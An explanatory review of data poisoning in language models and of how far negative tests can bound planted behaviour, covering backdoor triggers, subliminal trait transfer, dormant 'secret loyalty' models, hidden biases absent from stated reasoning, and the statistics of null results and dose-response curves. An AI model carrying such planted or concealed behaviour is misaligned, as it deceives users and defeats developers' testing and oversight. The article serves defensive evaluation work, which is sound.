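# How far tests can rule out hidden behaviours planted by data poisoning

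## Poisoned training data and what a negative test leaves open

Data poisoning means altering part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. The planted behaviour is the one the poisoned data is meant to produce. Much of the research concerns large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers can test a model for planted behaviour before they release it. If a test finds nothing, how much reassurance that gives depends on the dose (the amount of poison in the training data), how the test measured the model, and the model itself.

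### Where poison enters training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. In this stage, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model on far less data to make it an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests, or to fit it to a particular job.

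Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain that LoRA corrects each large weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices, whose width is called the rank. A rank-1 correction can change a weight matrix in only one direction, whereas a rank-256 correction can combine up to 256 directions.

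Poison can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. An adversary can edit parts of the public web, and Anthropic notes that anyone's blog post may end up in a model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers know less about how practical this would be. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

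Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and near-duplicate ransomware samples that attackers submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Evidence about large language models comes mostly from researchers who poison their own models. Unlike a developer with a model from an ordinary training run, these researchers know exactly what was planted.

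### Always on, triggered, or absorbed from another model

The simplest planted behaviour needs no special input to trigger it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

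A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger, some feature of the input, is present. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and normal text otherwise, so someone who never typed the phrase would have seen an ordinary model. Including 250 poisoned documents in the training data was enough to plant this backdoor in every model size they tried.

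In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences, without the instruction about owls. The student's preference for owls increased substantially. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, with computer code and written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and with a misaligned teacher. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers, who read many examples themselves, could reliably detect the trait in the data. This can happen without an attacker, because developers routinely train one model on another's output.

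Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains this. If teacher and student start from identical weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Their attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found transfer between small models with different starting weights, pretraining data and architectures, although it was usually far weaker than between copies of one model. Skills can transfer as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

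A negative result can be correct for one dataset size and not hold for a larger one. Nief and colleagues saw subliminal learning disappear under full fine-tuning on datasets of 10,000 examples each and concluded, too broadly, that it was an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) saw much the same in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* at 25,800 examples, where a rank-1 LoRA student named the teacher's favourite animal, the cat, 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. But with 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly.

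### What a test measures

A test's readout is its full measuring procedure: the prompts, what the tester records from the model, and how the tester scores it. Feng and colleagues asked each student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, drew 20 answers to each question, and counted the answers that contained the target animal. The usual score for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues report it alongside clean accuracy, which is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor scores high on both.

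A rate means little by itself. Nief and colleagues found that the open model Qwen2.5-7B already names the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before any fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers. Testers therefore want a control model that went through the same training on the same data without the poison. Comparing the two models separates the poison's effect from the other effects of training. In some of their experiments, Tang and colleagues gave the control students a placebo teacher, which had itself been fine-tuned, but on documents that never mention animals.

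The outcome of poisoning also depends partly on chance. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models, sometimes very different ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe, which used a model with 4 billion parameters and a dose of 0.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, their attack success rates ranged from 3.9% to 26.0%. A tester who saw only the weakest run would have badly underestimated how well the attack can work with that recipe.

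A test can flag a clean model, which is a false positive, or pass a poisoned one, which is a false negative. Testers usually fix the risk of a false positive in advance, often at 5%, by requiring a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The risk of a false negative then depends on the number of answers, the number of training runs and the size of the effect. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it is there. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a design would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. At 80% power, the test still misses an effect of that size one time in five, and it misses smaller effects more often.

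A test gives a null result when it finds no statistically clear difference between the tested model and an unpoisoned control. The confidence interval around the measured difference gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Suppose one test gives an interval from one percentage point below the control to one point above it, and another gives an interval from one point below to twenty above. Both are null results, but only the narrower interval excludes a ten-point effect. The null bound is the largest effect still compatible with a null result at a stated confidence level.

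An interval covers only the variation the tester sampled. A thousand answers from one model can give a precise estimate of that model's rate on those questions, but they don't establish what rate another training run would produce. For this reason, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned with five seeds per trait. Their plot of animal preferences shows the individual runs alongside the average and its 95% interval.

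### Five readings of "we found nothing"

A negative result may mean that the behaviour is absent. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in Ministral 8B, across every category of trait and both tasks they tried, while the same procedure gave large effects in Qwen. The Qwen students served as a rough positive control, a model known to carry the behaviour, and showed that the test can detect it. A stricter control would have been a Ministral model known to have the preference. The result also comes from a single training recipe, with rank-8 LoRA and 10,000 examples, and Feng and colleagues have shown how much such choices can change the effect.

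A test can also miss a behaviour that is too rare to appear in the sample. The backdoored models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* occasionally produced the planted output without the trigger. On one type of task, this happened in up to 0.04% of answers, or one in 2,500. If each answer is an independent draw, a test of 1,000 answers would miss a behaviour at that rate about two times in three. Over a million answers in use, the behaviour would appear about 400 times.

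A larger sample doesn't help if the behaviour appears only with a trigger that the tester never supplies. The trigger may simply be a type of task. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, 1% of the fine-tuning set, gave an average attack success rate of 38.8% on the targeted task across the models tested. On other tasks, the planted behaviour appeared in 0.47% of cases. The trigger may also be something that nobody designed as one. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The training used a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message) that introduced the model as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, the rank-8 student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers. The figure was 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default one, which was lower than before the training.

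Sometimes the prompts bring the behaviour out but the scoring misses it. Many of the student models that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, which counts as a miss, but mentioned their target animal in answers to everyday requests. Tests of general ability detect even less. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes social biases planted through harmless-looking text. Scores on three reasoning and coding benchmarks typically changed by no more than 0.1 points. But when another model judged open-ended answers, the share it found biased rose by as much as 61.6 percentage points, from 18.8%.

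Finally, damage to the model can hide an effect. Training can cause collapse, which leaves a model's outputs incoherent, repetitive or nearly all alike. A model that answers every question with the same broken string will not name an owl, even if it has acquired a preference for owls. Milder damage makes a preference harder to measure because fewer answers are valid. Among the Qwen students that van der Weijden and colleagues trained on animal data, valid answers fell from about 99% to about 50%. The preferences there were strong enough to show anyway, but a shift of a few points could easily go undetected with so many unusable answers. Feng and colleagues left out training settings that produced incoherent students, which keeps broken answers out of the measurement but means the results don't cover the damaged models.

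A developer can collect more answers to help catch a rare behaviour, and use a positive control to expose a readout that can't detect the behaviour, but has no comparably effective remedy for an unknown trigger. A missed behaviour matters more when the model helps to build its successors, because it may spread to them. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the poisoning of future models' training data as one of eight risk pathways. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers models with a secret loyalty to some person, either active all the time or dormant until someone supplies a password. Its author guesses that tests of outward behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but worries that this will change as models get better at hiding secrets. The author would prefer companies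 to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, so that they can search the data as well as question the model.

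## Turning a negative result into an upper bound

Collecting more replies from a model lets a tester rule out rarer behaviours. If none of the replies shows the behaviour, calculating an upper bound on how often it occurs takes one line of algebra. The calculation is harder if unpoisoned models show the behaviour too, if the replies depend on one another, or if the tester looks for many behaviours at once.

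### No occurrences in n replies

Suppose a model shows a planted behaviour in a fraction p of its replies, and each reply is an independent draw. One reply is clean with probability 1 − p, so n replies are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher rate. For 1,000 clean replies, the bound is 0.299%, or about one reply in 334.

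For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, this is about 3/n, a shortcut that doctors call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it for samples of more than 30 patients, both when reading studies that report no complications and when they have not yet had a disaster in their own practice. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect drug companies to use it.

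The same review warns that the rule can make an event nobody has observed look more common than it is. With a bound of 0.30%, the model's true rate of misbehaviour may be zero, but the bound is also consistent with about 3,000 occurrences in a million replies. A tester who wanted to exclude a rate of one in a million would need about three million clean replies.

The rule also works for subgroups, using each subgroup's own sample size. If the 1,000 replies cover ten kinds of task equally, each kind has only 100 replies and a bound of about 3%. A behaviour confined to one kind of task could therefore be ten times as common there as the overall bound.

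*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers check how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. Less thorough detection raises the upper bound. If a scorer catches only half of the occurrences of a behaviour and flags none in 1,000 replies, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.60%.

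### Exact and Wilson intervals

Two methods are commonly used to put an interval around a measured rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. A 95% interval excludes any rate at which the probability of a count as low as the observed one, or of a count as high, is below 2.5%. For zero events, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The formula in the previous section uses 0.05 instead of 0.025 because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error assigned to the upper end.

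The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation. It keeps every rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the observed rate is zero, the condition is p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n, which simplifies to

p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

The bounds for a sample with no occurrences are:

| Replies | 3/n | Exact, one-sided 95% | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided 95% | Wilson, two-sided 95% |
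|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.62% | 3.70% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.299% | 0.368% | 0.383% |

With 1,000 replies, choosing a one-sided or two-sided interval affects the upper bound more than the choice of method does. The methods also give nearly the same upper bound when the behaviour does occur. For 3 occurrences in 1,000 replies, the two-sided intervals are 0.06% to 0.87% (Clopper–Pearson) and 0.10% to 0.88% (Wilson).

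Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but are often wider than necessary. Wilson intervals come close to 95% on average but can fall below it for particular rates. For 0 events in 1,000 trials, the one-sided Wilson upper bound is 0.27%, while the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound is 0.30%. However, a model with a true rate of 0.27% would produce no events in 1,000 trials 6.7% of the time, so the Wilson bound gives only about 93% confidence. For a safety claim based on zero events, the exact bound is the better choice, and it's no harder to compute.

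The textbook interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. When the observed rate is zero, the standard error calculated from it is also zero, so the interval has zero width.

### When the control model shows the behaviour too

Unpoisoned models produce many of the behaviours that testers look for. The tester then has to compare two rates. Let the control model's rate be p₀ and the tested model's rate be p₁ = p₀ + δ, with n independent replies from each. The difference between the observed rates has a standard error of

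SE = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

In a two-sided 5% test, a difference is significant when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors (SE). If the true gap is δ, the observed gap is larger than δ − 0.84 SE in 80% of repetitions. The test therefore detects the difference 80% of the time when δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, which makes the minimum detectable effect 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE = 2.80 SE.

With a baseline of 1% and 1,000 replies per model, 2.80 SE would be 1.25 percentage points if both models had a rate of 1%. But the tested model's higher rate increases the standard error, so the tester puts the new value of p₁ back into the formula and repeats until the answer stops changing, at about 1.7 points. This design has an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that misbehaves in 2.7% of replies from a control that misbehaves in 1%.

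If unpoisoned models never showed the behaviour, one occurrence would be enough to flag a model, and 1,000 replies would have an 80% chance of containing at least one even if the behaviour's rate were only 0.16%. With a background rate of 1%, the smallest shift that 1,000 replies per model can detect is about ten times as large, at 1.7 points. For Qwen's 8.9% baseline preference for wolves, it is about 3.9 points. Sensitivity improves slowly with more data. At a 1% baseline, detecting a shift of 0.5 points takes about 7,700 replies per model.

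A tester can calculate the minimum detectable effect from the test's design before collecting any data, but the null bound depends on the results. Suppose both models show the behaviour in exactly 10 of 1,000 replies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.87 to +0.87 percentage points, so the null bound is about half the minimum detectable effect. An effect of one point would be incompatible with this result, although the same design would miss an effect of that size more often than not. Reporting only the minimum detectable effect can therefore understate what a null result excludes, or overstate it if the observed difference was large but fell just short of significance.

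### Equivalence tests and exclusion bounds

A null result may come from a test that was too small. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes an equivalence test as shifting the burden of proof, because the researcher has to show that a difference is small.

The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, then tests two hypotheses: that the true difference is at or below the negative margin, and that it is at or above the positive margin. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, they declare the models equivalent within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) states the same rule in terms of intervals, requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margins. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

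The upper test is enough if only an increase in the behaviour would matter. But training on poisoned data can also lower a behaviour's rate, as it did for Nief and colleagues' wolf-trained student under Qwen's default prompt. A two-sided test covers both increases and decreases.

A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Twelve models passed. For four of them, an ordinary test also found a significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

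An equivalence test also needs adequate power. In the earlier example, with a 1% baseline and 1,000 replies per model, the 90% interval extends about 0.73 percentage points either side of the observed difference. If the tester sets a margin of one percentage point, the models pass only if the observed difference is less than about 0.27 points in either direction. Two identical models would pass only about 45% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,700 replies per model.

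The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance for comparisons within a group of eight models. The gap to another group was 30 to 48 points, so a difference of 5 would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The paper also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. For a planted behaviour, the margin should depend on the harm. One extra percentage point would be harmless for answers that name an owl but intolerable for sabotaged code.

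Choosing the margin after seeing the results weakens the claim. *PRISM* (2026), which studies interventions on language models that call software tools, adopted a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after its outcomes were known, and labels the analysis exploratory. All five of its intervals fell within that margin, but one ran from −5.47 to +1.75, so a margin of 5 would have given four successes and one failure. Nobody can tell from the data which margin would have been chosen beforehand.

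A tester who hasn't set a margin can still report the smallest one that the data would have satisfied. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call this an exclusion bound. They studied what happens when a research pipeline replaces the language model that grades its proposals with a newer version. In one experiment they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether the gap between their scores closed. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. In another experiment the estimate was also small, at −0.082, but the exclusion bound was 0.427. Zhang and Yang treat that result as inconclusive, since an effect of 0.4 standard deviations could easily matter.

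A negative result from a poisoning test gives an exclusion bound, a valid confidence statement that the effect is no larger than some value. Every dataset yields such a bound, however small or noisy, so having one is no achievement in itself. Fixing a margin in advance adds a judgement, made before the result is known, about how large an effect would be acceptable. Zhang and Yang add that a bound on one round of a process does not limit the effect that could accumulate over many rounds. The same applies when each model helps to train the next.

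Exclusion bounds can be very tight. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models whether someone had just altered their internal computation. Over 11,216 paired trials, the AUROC (the probability that an altered run scores higher than an unaltered one) was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is pure guessing. An equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. A positive control supports the result, since a model fine-tuned to report such changes identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, though by the zero-event formula its true detection rate could be as low as 97%. The tight bound covers only the yes-or-no answers. In one of the eight models these answers never varied, but the stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

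### When replies are not independent

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how an equivalence result can depend on what one chooses to count. The paper concerns models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In one experiment, Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove a direction associated with a misaligned persona, then compared how much this reduced the model's leaning towards misaligned answers with how much it reduced its ability to portray a bad character. A useful edit would reduce the leaning much more than the ability.

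Nadaf found no clear difference. Before running the experiment, Nadaf set a margin of 0.4 standard deviations either way and required the 95% interval to fall inside it, a stricter requirement than the usual 90% interval. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. On these figures, the experiment ruled out a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

But the 195 probes behind the first measurement came from only 75 prompts, each with two or three alternative answers, and the 120 probes behind the second came from 24 items. Probes that share a prompt also share its topic and difficulty, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. When Nadaf recalculated with prompts as the unit, the interval extended beyond the margin and the minimum detectable effect exceeded 0.4. The test still found no significant difference but no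 longer established equivalence, and Nadaf reports this weaker conclusion.

The correction leaves the estimate much as it was and widens the interval. If a tester collects m replies to each question, and any two replies to the same question have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent replies by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of replies by this factor gives an effective sample size. Feng and colleagues' readout for animal preferences, with 50 questions and 20 answers to each, makes a convenient example. Suppose such a test found no occurrences in its 1,000 replies:

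| Correlation within a question | Effective sample size | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

To illustrate the last row, suppose a model always misbehaves on 5% of possible questions and never on the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 5%, but a random set of 50 questions has a 7.7% chance of including none of the questions that trigger it. Asking each question 20 times, or 2,000 times, would not reduce that chance.

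A clean sample gives no information about ρ, because a test with no occurrences can't show whether occurrences cluster. The tester has to assume a value, take one from a positive control, or use the worst case. Some evidence suggests that clustering can be strong. When Nadaf's fine-tuned models were asked eight standard questions, three of the questions never drew a misaligned answer, and one question dominated the results for every model. The untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400 replies to the same eight questions. Its upper bound would be 0.75% if the replies were independent, but it is 31% if each question counts as one observation.

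Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, gives an example of the same gap. The study concerns attacks on an AI agent's stored memory rather than poisoned training data, but the statistics carry over. Leong counted how often a particular warning sign appeared in the agent's logs during successful simulated attacks. In one condition, it appeared in 0 of 141 attacks. The two-sided Wilson upper bound is 2.65% if the trials are independent. But they came from only nine distinct scenarios, and the outcome was nearly the same every time within a scenario. Counting each scenario as one trial gives 0 of 9, which raises the bound to 29.9%.

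Prompts listed as distinct may be nearly identical. Even the number of scenarios had to be corrected. The test grid listed 36, but one of the factors meant to vary had no effect on the text, so the grid contained only 12 different texts.

Leong decided in advance to aim for an upper bound of 10% or less in each of several experimental conditions. The study found no violations of its main prediction in 289 trials across eight non-overlapping conditions, but when counted by scenario, none of the eight met the target. With no violations, the Wilson upper bound is z²/(n + z²), which takes 35 scenarios to fall below 10%, and the largest condition had 33. Leong withdrew earlier claims to have met the target. The bootstrap, a common alternative, would have hidden the problem. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, so if every observation is zero, every resample is zero too, and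 the resulting interval runs from 0 to 0.

The effective sample size shrinks further when scenarios contribute unequal numbers of trials. When Leong pooled two conditions after the fact, 35 scenarios gave a bound of 9.9%. A more conservative calculation that allows for the unequal trial counts raised the bound to 10.6%, back above the target.

The bound for independent replies, 0.30% for 0 in 1,000, still holds for the average rate on the questions asked, provided the model generates each reply separately. The wider bounds apply when the tester wants to generalise to other questions, which is usually the aim of a safety test. For this, 1,000 different questions with one reply each give much better evidence than 50 questions with 20 replies each. Similarly, 1,000 replies from one trained model still cover only one training run.

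### The price of testing many behaviours

A developer rarely knows which behaviour an attacker might have planted, so they may test for dozens. Suppose they test for 50, with 1,000 independent replies for each and a 5% error risk per bound. In the worst case, every behaviour has a true rate just above the 0.30% bound. Each test then has nearly a 5% chance of producing no instances of the behaviour. If the tests are independent, there is about a 92% chance that this happens in at least one of them and the developer wrongly concludes that the behaviour's rate is no higher than 0.30%.

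The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 50 behaviours, 0.05 becomes 0.001, and the bound for 1,000 clean replies becomes

1 − 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.69%.

All 50 bounds then hold at once with at least 95% confidence, regardless of how the tests depend on one another. The rule of three can't give this figure because it assumes a 5% error level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the full formula over the shortcut for this reason. The bound rises slowly as behaviours are added, because it depends on the logarithm of the error level. For 1,000 behaviours, it would be 0.99%.

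The correction isn't needed if the developer commits in advance to a single claim, that all 50 rates are below 0.30%, and abandons it if even one test fails. If any rate is above that limit, its test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the developer has at most a 5% chance of wrongly making the claim. For the same reason, TOST doesn't halve its error level, because both of its tests must pass. The correction is needed if the developer wants to report the clean results separately after some of the tests have failed.

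Searching for many possible differences from a control model makes each one harder to detect. With a 1% baseline and 1,000 replies per model, correcting for 50 tests raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) calculates this loss of sensitivity for an automated search for biases that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. A language model proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's gender or fluency in Spanish. For each attribute, the system then creates pairs of applications that differ in it and compares the decisions.

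Each search tested between 30 and 190 attributes, which left an error level of 0.0003 to 0.0016 for each one. Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a bias. If a share d of the pairs differ, the minimum detectable effect at the ordinary 5% level is about 2.80 × √(d/n). Arcuschin and colleagues assume that 20% differ and report these effects at 80% power:

| Pairs | 5% error level | 0.1% error level |
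|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

At the sample sizes Arcuschin and colleagues typically used, their search could reliably find effects of 4 to 5 points. The 52 biases it found ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.4, so many were smaller than it could reliably detect. A test with low power finds such effects only some of the time, which suggests that the search missed other biases of similar size. They acknowledge that they accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. They also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, which is less convincing, because estimates that only just clear a strict threshold have often been inflated by chance.

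They also tested the system on known cases by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes. The system found 85% of these hidden biases. It missed the other six because the step that checks the model's stated reasoning wrongly concluded that the model had disclosed the bias, and a power calculation cannot predict that kind of error.

Checking the results repeatedly as data comes in is another form of multiple testing, since each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues required much stronger evidence at early checks than at later ones, and dropped attributes that were unlikely to reach significance. This saved about a third of the cost of testing everything in full.

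Opinions differ on how many of a developer's preplanned tests belong in one correction. Nadaf groups tests together only if a researcher could have picked the best result from among them. A hypothesis fixed beforehand and tested on its own measure needs no correction for unrelated tests elsewhere in the paper. A broad search for planted behaviour clearly needs correction, because the developer will act on whichever result stands out.

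The effects of clustering and multiple testing also compound. Suppose a test looks for 50 behaviours, and one of them never occurs in 1,000 replies to 50 questions. In the worst case, all replies to a question behave alike, so there are effectively only 50 observations. The upper bound, corrected for testing 50 behaviours, is then 1 − 0.001^(1/50), or 12.9%. With 1,000 unrelated questions and one reply to each, it would be 0.69%.

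## Contamination dose and the shape of its effect

A null bound describes a model trained on one particular dose of poison, but testers often want to apply it to a different dose. A developer might deliberately train a model on a large amount of suspect data, find nothing, and hope that a smaller amount is safe too. Whether the smaller amount is safe depends on how the effect changes with the dose, and partly on how the developer measures the dose.

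### Count, share and exposure

Researchers can measure dose as the number of poisoned examples or as their share of the dataset. They calculate the share from examples or from tokens, and the two figures differ if poisoned documents are longer or shorter than clean ones. A third measure, exposure, multiplies the number of poisoned examples by the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data). Training for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned examples gives 50,000 exposures.

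A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that are standard for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. Keeping the share at 0.0035% for the larger model would have taken about 5,400 documents. The backdoor was about equally strong in both models, even though the poisoned share was 22 times smaller in the larger one.

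Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples directly, from 0.1% to 5%, with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. Training updates the weights after each batch of examples, and the arrangement of poisoned examples across batches mattered a little: when many shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of updates that involve poisoned examples matters, but leave this for further work.

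The number and share of poisoned examples don't fully describe a dose, because some examples have more effect than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of up to 60% after training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset, but only 20% after training on a different 5%. Later training can also change a dose's effect. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) reports backdoors that had success rates of 0–0.2% after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on clean data, those rates rose to 40–98% on inputs like those in training. A null result therefore applies only to the dose and stage of training tested.

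### Four dose-response shapes

If the effect is proportional to the dose, each extra poisoned example increases it by the same amount. This can hold only at low doses, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* succeeded about 92% of the time at a dose of 0.1%, so doubling the dose could not double the effect.

In a threshold curve, the effect stays near zero up to some dose and then climbs quickly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such a curve for harmless facts. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how well models recalled the facts in them. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but about 80% of them at 40%. More exposure didn't help below the threshold.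 A model with 70 million parameters, trained on data with 20% biographies, still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces prediction error most. When biographies make up less than a critical share of the data, learning the web text reduces error more. The share matters here, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered. A plausible reason for the difference is that learning hundreds of thousands of biographies takes capacity that the web text also needs, while a backdoor is a single rule that takes little. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that models learned more biographies when the dataset contained fewer of them, so that each appeared more often.

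A saturating curve rises quickly and then levels off. One experiment by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, combines a threshold with saturation. They fine-tuned the small open model Gemma-3-4b-it on lists of numbers written by a teacher under instructions to answer in German, then counted how often the student answered ordinary questions in German. With no clean data in the mix, the average of each run's highest rate was:

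| Poisoned examples | Runs | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 3 | 0% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 6% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 26% |
| 75,000 | 3 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 7 | 76% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 100% |

The curve can also rise and then fall, so that adding poison beyond some point weakens the planted behaviour. Clarke and colleagues also found this shape when they mixed the poison with clean data.

### Carrying a bound from one dose to another

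Suppose a null result at dose D shows that the effect there is at most U. If the effect is monotonic, meaning that it never decreases as the dose rises, then it is also at most U at every lower dose. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a monotonic curve for poisoned reasoning examples, with attack success rising from 0% on clean data to over 80% at a dose of 2%.

Reducing the bound in proportion to the dose requires a stronger condition:

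E(d) ≤ (d/D) × E(D).

Scaling a bound down in proportion to dose is valid only if each poisoned example has, on average, no more effect at the lower dose than at the higher one. Saturating curves break this condition. Suppose a test at 1,000 poisoned examples gives a bound of 1%. Proportional scaling would give a bound of 0.1% at 100 examples. But if the curve has the form M × d/(d + 100), where d is the dose and M is the highest level the effect can reach, the effect at 100 examples is 55% of the effect at 1,000, so it could be as high as 0.55%. The Gemma results show the same pattern at larger doses, where halving the dose from 200,000 examples to 100,000 only reduced the rate from 100% to 76%.

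Extrapolating to higher doses is riskier if the effect may have a threshold. At 15,000 examples, none of Gemma's 150 answers at the end of training was in German, which gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the rate of German answers if the answers are independent. Scaling that bound in proportion to the dose gives 13% at 100,000 examples, but the measured rate was 76%.

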